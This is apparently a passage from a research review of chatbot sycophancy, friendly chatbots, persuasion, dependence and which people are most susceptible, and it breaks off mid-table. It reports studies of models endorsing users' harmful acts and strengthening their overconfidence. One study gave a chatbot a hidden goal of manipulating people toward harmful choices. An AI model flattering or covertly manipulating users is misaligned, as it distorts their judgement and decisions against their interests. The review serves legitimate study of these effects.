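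A model's rank can also depend on the task. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested chatbots on dental and facial diagnoses, with and without misleading cues. Claude's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 39% with an ordinary cue and to 33% with an authoritative one. Gemini's fell from 65% to 53% and 32.5% respectively, and ChatGPT and Grok also did worse with both cues. The chatbots were often wrong even without a cue, so they may have had little confidence in their diagnoses. Deferring to an apparent expert can be sensible for someone who is unsure, but a user can't tell from the answer alone whether the chatbot had good reason to agree.

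## What do agreeable and friendly chatbots do to people's judgement?

Tests of sycophancy measure only what a model writes, so researchers have studied how agreeable answers affect readers in conversations about quarrels, politics and small financial decisions. Their results conflict, partly because some studies compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one, while others compared it with no advice.

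### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of posts where members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and in 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The 49% average appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the forum posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated.

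The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or took the forum's view. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel from their own lives that resembled one of four examples, then discussed it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint that they chose situations that were ambiguous, so that people's views could shift, and minor, to avoid distress.

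Each person exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot that, by random assignment, either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The endorsing version did so about as often as commercial chatbots. Participants then rated themselves and the chatbot on seven-point scales:

| Outcome of the live chat | Endorsing minus disapproving chatbot (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
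| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

On a 0 to 100 scale, the first two differences would be about 17 and 8 points. Both differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people had no settled view of a quarrel they had only just read about. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

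The endorsing chatbot may have had this effect partly because its replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Suppose the nurse has refused to swap a shift with a colleague. An agreeable chatbot might tell her that she was exhausted and had every right to refuse, without asking why the colleague needed the night off. Even if everything it said was true, she would be less likely to apologise.

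The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from agreement. In the live chat, people rated how right they were at about 5.2 out of 7 on average after the chatbot endorsed them, and 4.2 after it disapproved. Agreement accounts for all of that difference if people would have given themselves 4.2 without any advice, but none of it if they would have given themselves 5.2, in which case the critical chatbot made them reconsider. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took these as approval. A group that received no advice would have avoided that problem.

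The effects remained when the researchers accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, not only people who are already vulnerable. In one experiment, though, people with a more positive attitude to AI became surer that they were right, and in another, agreement had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. But people rated the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, so they may have called it objective because it had convinced them.

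The lack of other differences is weaker evidence, because an experiment with 800 people can measure an average effect well and still miss a larger effect in a small group. The results suggest that sycophancy affects a broad range of people, but they don't show that it affects all of them equally.

A warm, human-like style didn't change how much a chatbot's agreement influenced people's judgement. When people were told that a human had written the reply, they trusted the writer more and rated the reply more highly, but the agreement influenced them about as much as when they thought it came from an AI. Many described the agreeable chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

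### Agreement about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) included a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In their first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to affirm some people's views on gun control and to question other people's. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Hedrih (2026) describes this experiment in detail in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

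The researchers measured how extreme each opinion was, based on its distance from the middle of the scale, and how certain people were of it. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group and lowered certainty.

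Eder and colleagues had no control group, so they could not tell whether disagreement moves people more than agreement does. Rathje's team did have one and found effects of similar size in both directions, so their study offers little evidence that disagreement is more powerful.

GPT-4o without special instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The main result is therefore better evidence of what a deliberately agreeable chatbot can do than of what an ordinary one does.

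A third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of agreement and facts separately. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, while others only validated or challenged the person's opinion. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. However, people enjoyed the agreeable chatbots because of the validation.

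Suppose the nurse complains about the charge on drivers. If a chatbot tells her she is right to be angry, it will please her but may not change her opinion much. It is more likely to strengthen her opinion if it lists three cities where such charges hurt low-paid workers and leaves out the cities where they didn't. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that facts did more than tailoring to make a chatbot persuasive.

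People may not notice when an agreeable chatbot is one-sided. In Rathje's experiments, they saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though the researchers had instructed both to take a side. Talking to an agreeable chatbot also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

### When agreeable advice moved people the other way

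The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which covers a much wider range of decisions. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten of 30 possible decisions, such as how much money to invest, how much to give to a stranger or how much tax somebody owed. Most of the decisions affected participants' pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide without advice, talk to an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

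The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the person's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. Yet it moved people away from their leanings. Suppose that, without advice, people who lean towards generosity give a stranger $2.00 on average and people who lean towards keeping the money give $0.60. If the chatbot changes these averages to $1.90 and $0.70, the gap narrows from $1.40 to $1.20. Across all 30 choices, the gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, with significant narrowing in ten choices and significant widening in one.

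Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

A likely explanation is that 38% of the considerations the chatbot raised went against the person's leaning. Someone deciding alone may think of fewer opposing considerations, so even a biased adviser can give them a more balanced view. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

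Sycophancy still had an effect. The chatbot with extra instructions was 59 points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the person's leaning, and it narrowed the gap significantly less. People who talked to it ended up about as far apart as people who had received no advice, so the additional agreement roughly cancelled the benefit of the information.

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng's team didn't compare the agreeable chatbot with no advice, so the two teams' results may not conflict. Their findings also fit with Rathje's experiments, in which the ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found that their own chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average.

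The type of task may also matter. Most people have little pride at stake in a choice they first heard about a minute ago, but admitting fault in a real quarrel affects how they see themselves. The chatbot can also calculate a tax bill better than the user can, but it has heard only one side of the quarrel. Adding a group that gets no advice to Cheng's live-chat experiment would show whether ordinary chatbots make people more self-righteous or just fail to correct them.

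### Is strengthening a belief persuasion?

In everyday speech, persuading someone usually means bringing them to a view they didn't hold. By that standard, an agreeable chatbot doesn't persuade anyone. If the nurse's opposition to the charge rises from 80 to 83 out of 100, she still opposes it and will probably vote the same way. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* makes a similar distinction between friends, who sometimes surprise us in ways that change our character, and chatbots that adapt to their users, which are more likely to reinforce the character those users already have.

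Persuasion experiments use a broader definition of persuasion, which counts any difference from the control group. This seems better for chatbots, because reinforcing an opinion can change what people do. For example, someone who would have changed her mind and apologised after a day's thought may keep her opinion and not apologise if a chatbot tells her she was right.

Reinforcement is easy to miss in an ordinary persuasion experiment. Suppose half the participants start at 80 and half at 20, and an agreeable chatbot moves them to 83 and 17. The average is 50 before and after, so comparing averages shows no effect. Researchers have to measure each person's change relative to their starting position, as both Rathje's team and Conlon and Schwardmann did.

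Researchers also need to measure certainty separately, because people can become surer of an opinion without becoming more extreme. Greater certainty isn't always a bad sign. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people became more confident that they had made the right decision even as the chatbot moved them away from their first leaning. In the tasks with correct answers, they had some reason to be more confident.

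Confidence becomes a problem when it grows without good evidence. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 60% chance that the charge will cost night staff more than it saves them, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A chatbot gives her three facts, each twice as likely to turn up if she is right. If she treats them as a fair sample, her odds double three times, to 12 to 1, or 92%. But if the chatbot would have found three supporting facts whether or not she was right, she has learned almost nothing from them and should stay near 60%.

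Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) as evidence that using AI can worsen confirmation bias in a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. People learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guess that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and test only examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. Each success makes them more confident, but the actual rule is that the numbers increase. A chatbot that keeps suggesting sets like 20, 22, 24 would be agreeable and accurate, but would never help them discover that their guess is too narrow.

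### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The experiments described so far lasted minutes and varied how much a chatbot agreed with its user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend, and ran the experiment for four weeks. A "relationship-seeking" chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, talks about itself and expresses care for the user. At the other extreme, the chatbot is formal and impersonal.

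Instructions in a prompt can make a chatbot friendly, but users can talk it into behaving differently. Kirk's team changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in a series of layers before it picks the next word. The researchers found a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, that makes friendly replies more likely when the program adds it at one of the middle layers:

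- steered numbers = original numbers + *λ* × steering vector

The multiplier *λ* controls how friendly the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is very friendly, and at −1 the program subtracts the vector and the model becomes cold. To find the vector, the researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message, one friendly and one reserved. They adjusted the vector's numbers until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the reserved ones more likely. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, it hardly changed, whereas models given only written instructions changed a great deal.

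The researchers applied this method to Llama 3.1 70B and randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the UK to one of five values of *λ*, from −1 to 1. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about their own lives or about UK policy. For half of them, the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

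The table compares the friendly settings with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold chatbots (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

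People became somewhat more reliant on the friendly chatbots but did not find them any more helpful. The measure of reliance combined acting on what the chatbot said with wanting to consult it between sessions.

Appeal and attachment peaked at a friendliness level (*λ*) of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, possibly because the chatbot's displays of emotion seemed excessive for a machine. The researchers also scored the friendliness of 100 models from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a *λ* of 0.28, and scores had risen each year, so developers were moving towards the level that had the most effect on people.

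The friendly chatbots slightly improved people's mood during conversations, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to lasting wellbeing. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so even a small average benefit or harm is unlikely over four weeks. There was also no clear difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social contact. Longer and heavier use might have other effects, particularly on people who were already lonely.

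Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the chatbot, or on their wellbeing, although they did notice it. They rated how well the chatbot remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory shifted their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points, while a friendly manner shifted it by over 14. Memory may have added little because a friendly manner already feels personal. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendly one rated it 13 points higher for remembering them than those with a cold one did.

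This result is consistent with the small added effect of tailoring in political conversations, although it concerns attachment instead of persuasion. Kirk's team also had participants discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the chatbots, but kept those results for a separate paper, so the trial doesn't yet show whether attachment makes people easier to persuade.

The study found one change in belief. After a month, people who had talked to friendly chatbots were 4.9 points more inclined than the others to believe that AI systems are really conscious or have feelings, though most still didn't believe this. A single session had no such effect. Repeated conversations with a chatbot that claims to have feelings apparently influenced people's views of AI in general.

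Some of these effects may have come from the model agreeing with people, because the friendlier settings also made it more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a *λ* of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of *λ*. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also found that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic.

### Wanting something more while liking it less

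Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking an experience (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern.

At the first session, people found the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to find the friendly chatbots less engaging and the cold ones more so. Their sadness that the week's conversations were over rose by about 1.9 points a week, and faster with friendlier chatbots, but they felt less understood over time.

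At the end, participants could either leave at once or say goodbye to their chatbot, which took unpaid time. About 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice as high among people who had used the chatbot for a month as among those who had used it once, but the researchers did not assign people to these two groups at random. Within the month-long group, people said goodbye to friendly and cold chatbots at similar rates overall, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest one.

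Kirk and colleagues then looked at how each person's ratings changed over the month, using sadness at the end of each week as the measure of wanting:

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more but wanted it less | 13.8% |

The researchers regard the 23% as showing signs of dependency. Friendly chatbots led to about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used one instead of a cold chatbot. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed their emotions with a friendly chatbot, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one.

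"Dependency" may be too strong a word for many of them. The classification depends on whether each person's ratings went up or down, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly could count. The rise in sadness also came mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect sorrow that the chats were ending rather than an inability to stop. The comparison between friendly and cold chatbots is more informative than the 23%, because both groups were about to lose their chatbot.

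The four patterns describe how people responded over the month, but the paper doesn't establish which kinds of people were prone to each. Before the trial, younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have sought companionship or emotional support from it. The main results held when the researchers accounted for such differences and for whether people had been sceptical or enthusiastic about friendly AI, but the effects may still have been larger for some people than for others.

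### Why early ratings mislead

The appeal of friendly chatbots fades, which is a problem for developers who choose between models by asking people to rate single conversations. A test on the first day would have favoured the friendly chatbots by 11 points for engagement, nearly three times their advantage on the twentieth. The gap shrank by about 0.36 points a session. At that rate it would have closed after roughly another 11 sessions, but the trial ended too early to tell.

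A less reliable chatbot can also get higher ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one given no special instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right at the end 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic.

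The researchers then had 200 people discuss three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. On five-point scales, the accurate version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. People also rated the accurate version as less respectful than any of the others. With every version, people changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions. The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a moderate difference in influence, but the versions differed much more clearly in approval.

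People became less sure of themselves in 14% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 4% of those with the ordinary version. Some users may have disliked the accurate version for that reason, although losing confidence can be a sensible response to a good objection. Its tone may also have put them off, since the instructions changed both how much the chatbot agreed and how it spoke.

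More agreement doesn't always make people like a chatbot more. Naveed and Fain found that neither sycophantic version earned higher ratings than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) varied friendliness and sycophancy separately and found that agreement made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust in it. Ordinary chatbots may already be close to the level of agreement users like best. If so, pursuing higher ratings would not make them much more sycophantic, but it would discourage developers from making them less so.

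Some effects may never show up in users' ratings of a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a working paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic chatbots gave people emotional support straight away, but over time people found dealing with others more effortful and less rewarding. They might still rate the chatbot highly after every conversation and blame their friends for the change.

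## Which traits predict who is persuaded?

An average effect of 8 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that half the people moved by 16 and the rest didn't move. Cheng and colleagues concluded from their experiments on quarrels that almost anyone can be susceptible to an agreeable chatbot, but differences between groups are much harder to detect than an average effect. The clearest differences researchers have found so far concern what people already think and know about the topic. The evidence on personality, age and education is weaker and often contradictory.

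### AI's advantage over human persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the largest searches for differences in who is persuaded. It compared how well AI and people persuade, and its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, then talked to a persuader without knowing whether it was an AI. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to professional canvassers and to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

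In the first two experiments, AI moved people by an average of 13.9 points. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the same AI. AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. When 2,782 participants rated the issues again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, AI raised charity donations by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

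The team then tested whether 14 characteristics of the participants changed the size of AI's advantage. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only two did. AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people who agreed relatively little with the proposal beforehand (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those who agreed relatively strongly (the 75th). It was also 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. AI had a statistically significant advantage in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups.

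The result for prior attitude may show how much room people had to move rather than how persuadable they were. Suppose an AI closes 20% of the gap between a person's rating and 100, and a human persuader closes 10%. Someone who starts at 20 moves 16 points with the AI and 8 with the human, a difference of 8. Someone who starts at 70 moves 6 points with the AI and 3 with the human, a difference of 3. As for knowledge, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and more of them would have been new to someone who knew little about the issue.

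These tests examine whether AI's advantage over human persuaders differs between groups, not which groups AI persuades most. Suppose human persuaders move young people by 9 points and older people by 3, while AI moves young people by 15 and older people by 9. AI's advantage is 6 points in both groups, so age would not show up as a moderator, even though AI moves young people much further. The 12 characteristics that made no clear difference to AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis could still make people easier to persuade in general.

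Prior attitude seems to affect how much AI itself persuades people. In the earlier UK experiments by Hackenburg's team, the most persuasive combination of methods had a much larger estimated effect on people who initially disagreed than on participants as a whole.

### Trust and personality over four weeks

The strongest claim that personality matters comes from *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), part of the Italian project Talk2AI. The study followed 770 adults who each had four weekly conversations with a language model. Each person discussed the same topic every time, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their view and how strong their original arguments were.

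People reported more opinion change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or were higher in need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. The researchers predicted each rating with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It accounted for 34% of the variation in reported opinion change. Its typical error was about 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 31 points for guessing the average every time, so it was of limited use for predicting any one person's answer. The 34% may also be too high, because the researchers chose the forest's inputs by looking for the best fit to the same data.

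A second statistical model separated lasting differences between people from everything else:

| Source of variation in reported opinion change | Share |
|---|---|
| Everything in the model, including traits, topic and features of the conversation | 17.4% |
| Other lasting differences between people | 38.0% |
| Remaining differences between one person's conversations, including chance | 44.6% |

Some people consistently reported more change than others, but the traits measured explain only a small part of this difference. Some of the 38% may reflect how people use a slider rather than how much they were persuaded, since one person might choose 60 for the same change of mind that another would rate 20.

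The links with trust and personality don't show that these traits cause people to change their minds. An agreeable person may say out of politeness that a conversation influenced them. Someone who found the first conversation convincing may trust the model more by the second. People who use chatbots at work might both trust them more and hold weaker views on the topics in the study. The study also had no control group, and people's confidence in their original arguments mostly changed little. The "only" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, because finding somewhat more reported change among people with a trait doesn't show that others can't be persuaded.

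Researchers would have to vary people's trust at random to find out whether trust itself makes them easier to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for a particular answer. In one experiment, the assistant argued for the right answers in the first four discussions with some participants, and for wrong answers with others. In the fifth discussion, it argued for a wrong answer with everyone.

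When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, the assistant with the good record persuaded 67% of them in the fifth discussion, compared with 21% for the one with the bad record. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant. Trust in a particular assistant can therefore make people easier to persuade, at least when they have seen that it was right before.

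A person's general attitude to AI seems to matter less. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people's trust in AI did not predict how much AI persuaded them. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), trust in AI did not predict who reversed a judgement. A nurse might distrust chatbots in general but rely on one that has given her correct bus times for a month.

Jones and colleagues also found the opposite of the Italian result for need for cognition. Across the three experiments that measured it, the assistant's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. The results may differ because the two studies measured different things. People who enjoy thinking may be more likely to notice and report that a conversation has influenced them, and also better at spotting a wrong answer to a physics question. That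 would fit the elaboration likelihood model, but this explanation is a guess because neither study varied the strength of the arguments independently.

The same experiments included a questionnaire designed to measure how easily a person is persuaded. In the pooled data, people who scored one standard deviation higher were only 3.9 percentage points more likely to give in, for example 54% instead of 50%. Within the individual experiments, the link was weak and inconsistent.

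### Who gives in to a manipulative assistant?

Traits might matter more when a chatbot is actively trying to exploit people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 adults three imaginary problems each. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle an emotional difficulty, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking to one of three versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to help the user, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden goal plus a list of psychological tactics. All three were given the person's personality scores.

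With the helpful version, people switched to a harmful option in 28% of the product choices and 13% of the emotional ones. With the two manipulative versions, they switched in about 60% of the product choices and 42% of the emotional ones. The list of tactics made no clear difference to these rates.

The results for individual traits were much weaker. In the product choices, people with lower self-esteem made worse switches. In the emotional choices, people who felt more bound by social norms and the duty to return favours made better switches. Age, education, trust in AI, social support and the five main personality traits had no significant link with either outcome. The analysis estimated 54 coefficients for background and personal factors, 27 for each set of choices. Only two reached the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 2.7 or so expected by chance if none of the factors mattered.

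Even if the link with self-esteem is real, it doesn't show that low self-esteem makes people easier to manipulate. Sabour and colleagues estimated how each trait related to decisions across all three versions together, so people with low self-esteem might have made worse choices with the helpful version too. To test whether self-esteem changes the effect of manipulation, the researchers would have to compare that effect in people with low and high self-esteem. They also excluded anyone with a current mental or physical illness, which was a sensible protection but removed some of the people who might have been most vulnerable.

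### Age, education and knowledge of AI

The evidence on age is mixed. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment with tailored messages, older people were persuaded more, though this may have been due to chance. In the Italian study, age helped to predict how human the chatbot seemed but was not an important predictor of opinion change. *When AI Persuades* (2026) examined how far people trusted an AI's explanations when some were deliberately misleading. Older participants tended to lower their trust more when an explanation was misleading, which suggests that they were better at distinguishing misleading explanations from accurate ones. People with graduate degrees also seemed more resistant than those with less education. But that study measured trust, not persuasion. The result for the assistant with the good record shows that trust can affect persuasion, but a difference in trust may not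 always lead to a difference in persuasion.

AI literacy scores did not predict how much AI persuaded people in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, and Yazan and colleagues found no link between AI literacy and how far people's confidence in the experts moved. These scores may measure the wrong kind of knowledge. The nurse could understand that a chatbot predicts the next word and still not know whether its figure for the bus budget is correct. Knowing about council finances might help the nurse check it, which would fit the finding that issue knowledge reduced AI's advantage over human persuaders.

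### Confidence in the answer

People's confidence in their answer to a particular question predicts persuasion more consistently than most of these traits. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, people were more likely to reverse a judgement if they had less confidence in it or found the question difficult. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade.

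Confidence protected people most when they were right. Jones's team estimated that an AI arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in the correct one, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who started with a wrong answer, the same increase in confidence reduced the AI's success only from 83% to 77%. A confident person who is right may know why, and can use that reason to counter the chatbot. Political questions often have no correct answer, so confidence might work differently there. Sabour's team found no link between confidence and harmful switches, although their study was small.

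Unlike a personality trait, a person's confidence also varies from subject to subject. The nurse may be hard to persuade about whether she can get home at six in the morning, but easy to persuade about sanctions against a country she knows little about. Knowing which subjects each person is unsure about would then be more useful than a list of persuadable people.

### Why moderators are hard to find

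Many of these studies found no clear difference between groups, but most were too small to detect a moderate one. Suppose a chatbot moves people with some trait by 10 points and everyone else by 6. If half the population has the trait, the average effect is 8 points but the difference between the groups is only 4, which is harder to detect.

Now suppose that researchers test *N* people, half of whom have the trait, and randomly assign half of each group to the chatbot. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings, then:

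- standard error of the average effect: √(*σ*² / (*N*/2) + *σ*² / (*N*/2)) = 2*σ* / √*N*
- standard error of the effect in one group of *N*/2 people: 2*σ* / √(*N*/2)
- standard error of the difference between the two groups' effects: √2 × 2*σ* / √(*N*/2) = 4*σ* / √*N*

The difference between the groups therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect, and it is also half as large, so its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the researchers need 4², or 16, times as many people to detect the difference as reliably as the average effect.

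To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold, it has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. With a standard deviation of 15 points, after allowing for people's earlier ratings, the numbers are:

| What the researchers want to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 8 points | 110 |
| A 4-point difference, if 50% of people have the trait | 1,764 |
| A 4-point difference, if 10% of people have the trait | 4,900 |

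Real studies often need more than this. The Italian study and Sabour's both measured each of the five main personality traits with just two questions, and imprecise measurement makes real differences look smaller. Testing many traits also increases the risk of false positives. With 14 independent tests at the 5% threshold, there is a 51% chance of at least one even if no trait matters. Correcting for this, as Hackenburg's team did, makes real differences harder to detect.

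A null result is still informative if the study is precise enough. In an experiment with 1,000 people and the same standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two equal groups would extend about 3.7 points either way. An estimated difference of zero would rule out one group moving 16 points and the other not moving at all, but not effects of 9.8 and 6.2 points, which would make one group more than one and a half times as susceptible as the other.

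By this standard, the contest between AI and human persuaders gives some of the most informative null results. It detected a 1.6-point gap between people who knew more about an issue and those who knew less, so it would probably have detected gaps of several points for other traits it measured equally well. But these null results apply only to AI's advantage over human persuaders.

Finding out who responds most to tailoring would be much harder still. With a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting the average gain of 0.43 points found in the earlier UK experiments would take about 38,000 people divided between tailored and untailored chatbots. Detecting a difference half that size in how much tailoring affects two equally large groups would take about 610,000 people, roughly eight times as many as took part in those experiments. A smaller study could identify a more responsive group only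 if tailoring affected its members very differently from everyone else.

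## Are people with social difficulties more susceptible?

People who are lonely or find others hard to talk to may find a chatbot easier company, and many researchers worry that this makes them easier to influence. The worry combines three claims: that, compared with other people, they talk to chatbots more, grow more attached to them, and change their beliefs more in each conversation. The first two can be true without the third. Suppose the nurse has just moved to a new city and her night shifts leave her little time to make friends. She might chat with her chatbot every evening and miss it when it is unavailable, yet be no more willing than her colleagues to accept its opinion of the charge on drivers.

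### Loneliness and heavy use

Loneliness could increase a chatbot's influence. Dohnány and colleagues note that it makes people more likely to have long or frequent conversations with chatbots and to see human qualities in technology. Lonely people might also confide more, giving the chatbot more information with which to tailor its answers, and might have fewer friends to question what it tells them.

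Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe a four-week trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with ChatGPT. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. Participants used it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and asked them to discuss personal matters, practical ones or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that seems compulsive or unhealthy.

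Fang and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that neither the voice nor the topic significantly affected these outcomes. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) had reported less loneliness and dependence with the voice versions, but only after adjusting for how long people used them. That adjustment can mislead, because the version someone received may have affected how long they used it.

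How much people chose to use the chatbot better predicted how they fared. The heaviest users ended the month with less contact with other people, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. People who trusted ChatGPT more, or felt more drawn to it socially, also tended to be more dependent on it. On average, participants were less lonely by the end but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change.

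The heaviest users had been only slightly less sociable than the others to begin with, as Phang and colleagues' correlations show:

| What they compared | Correlation | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
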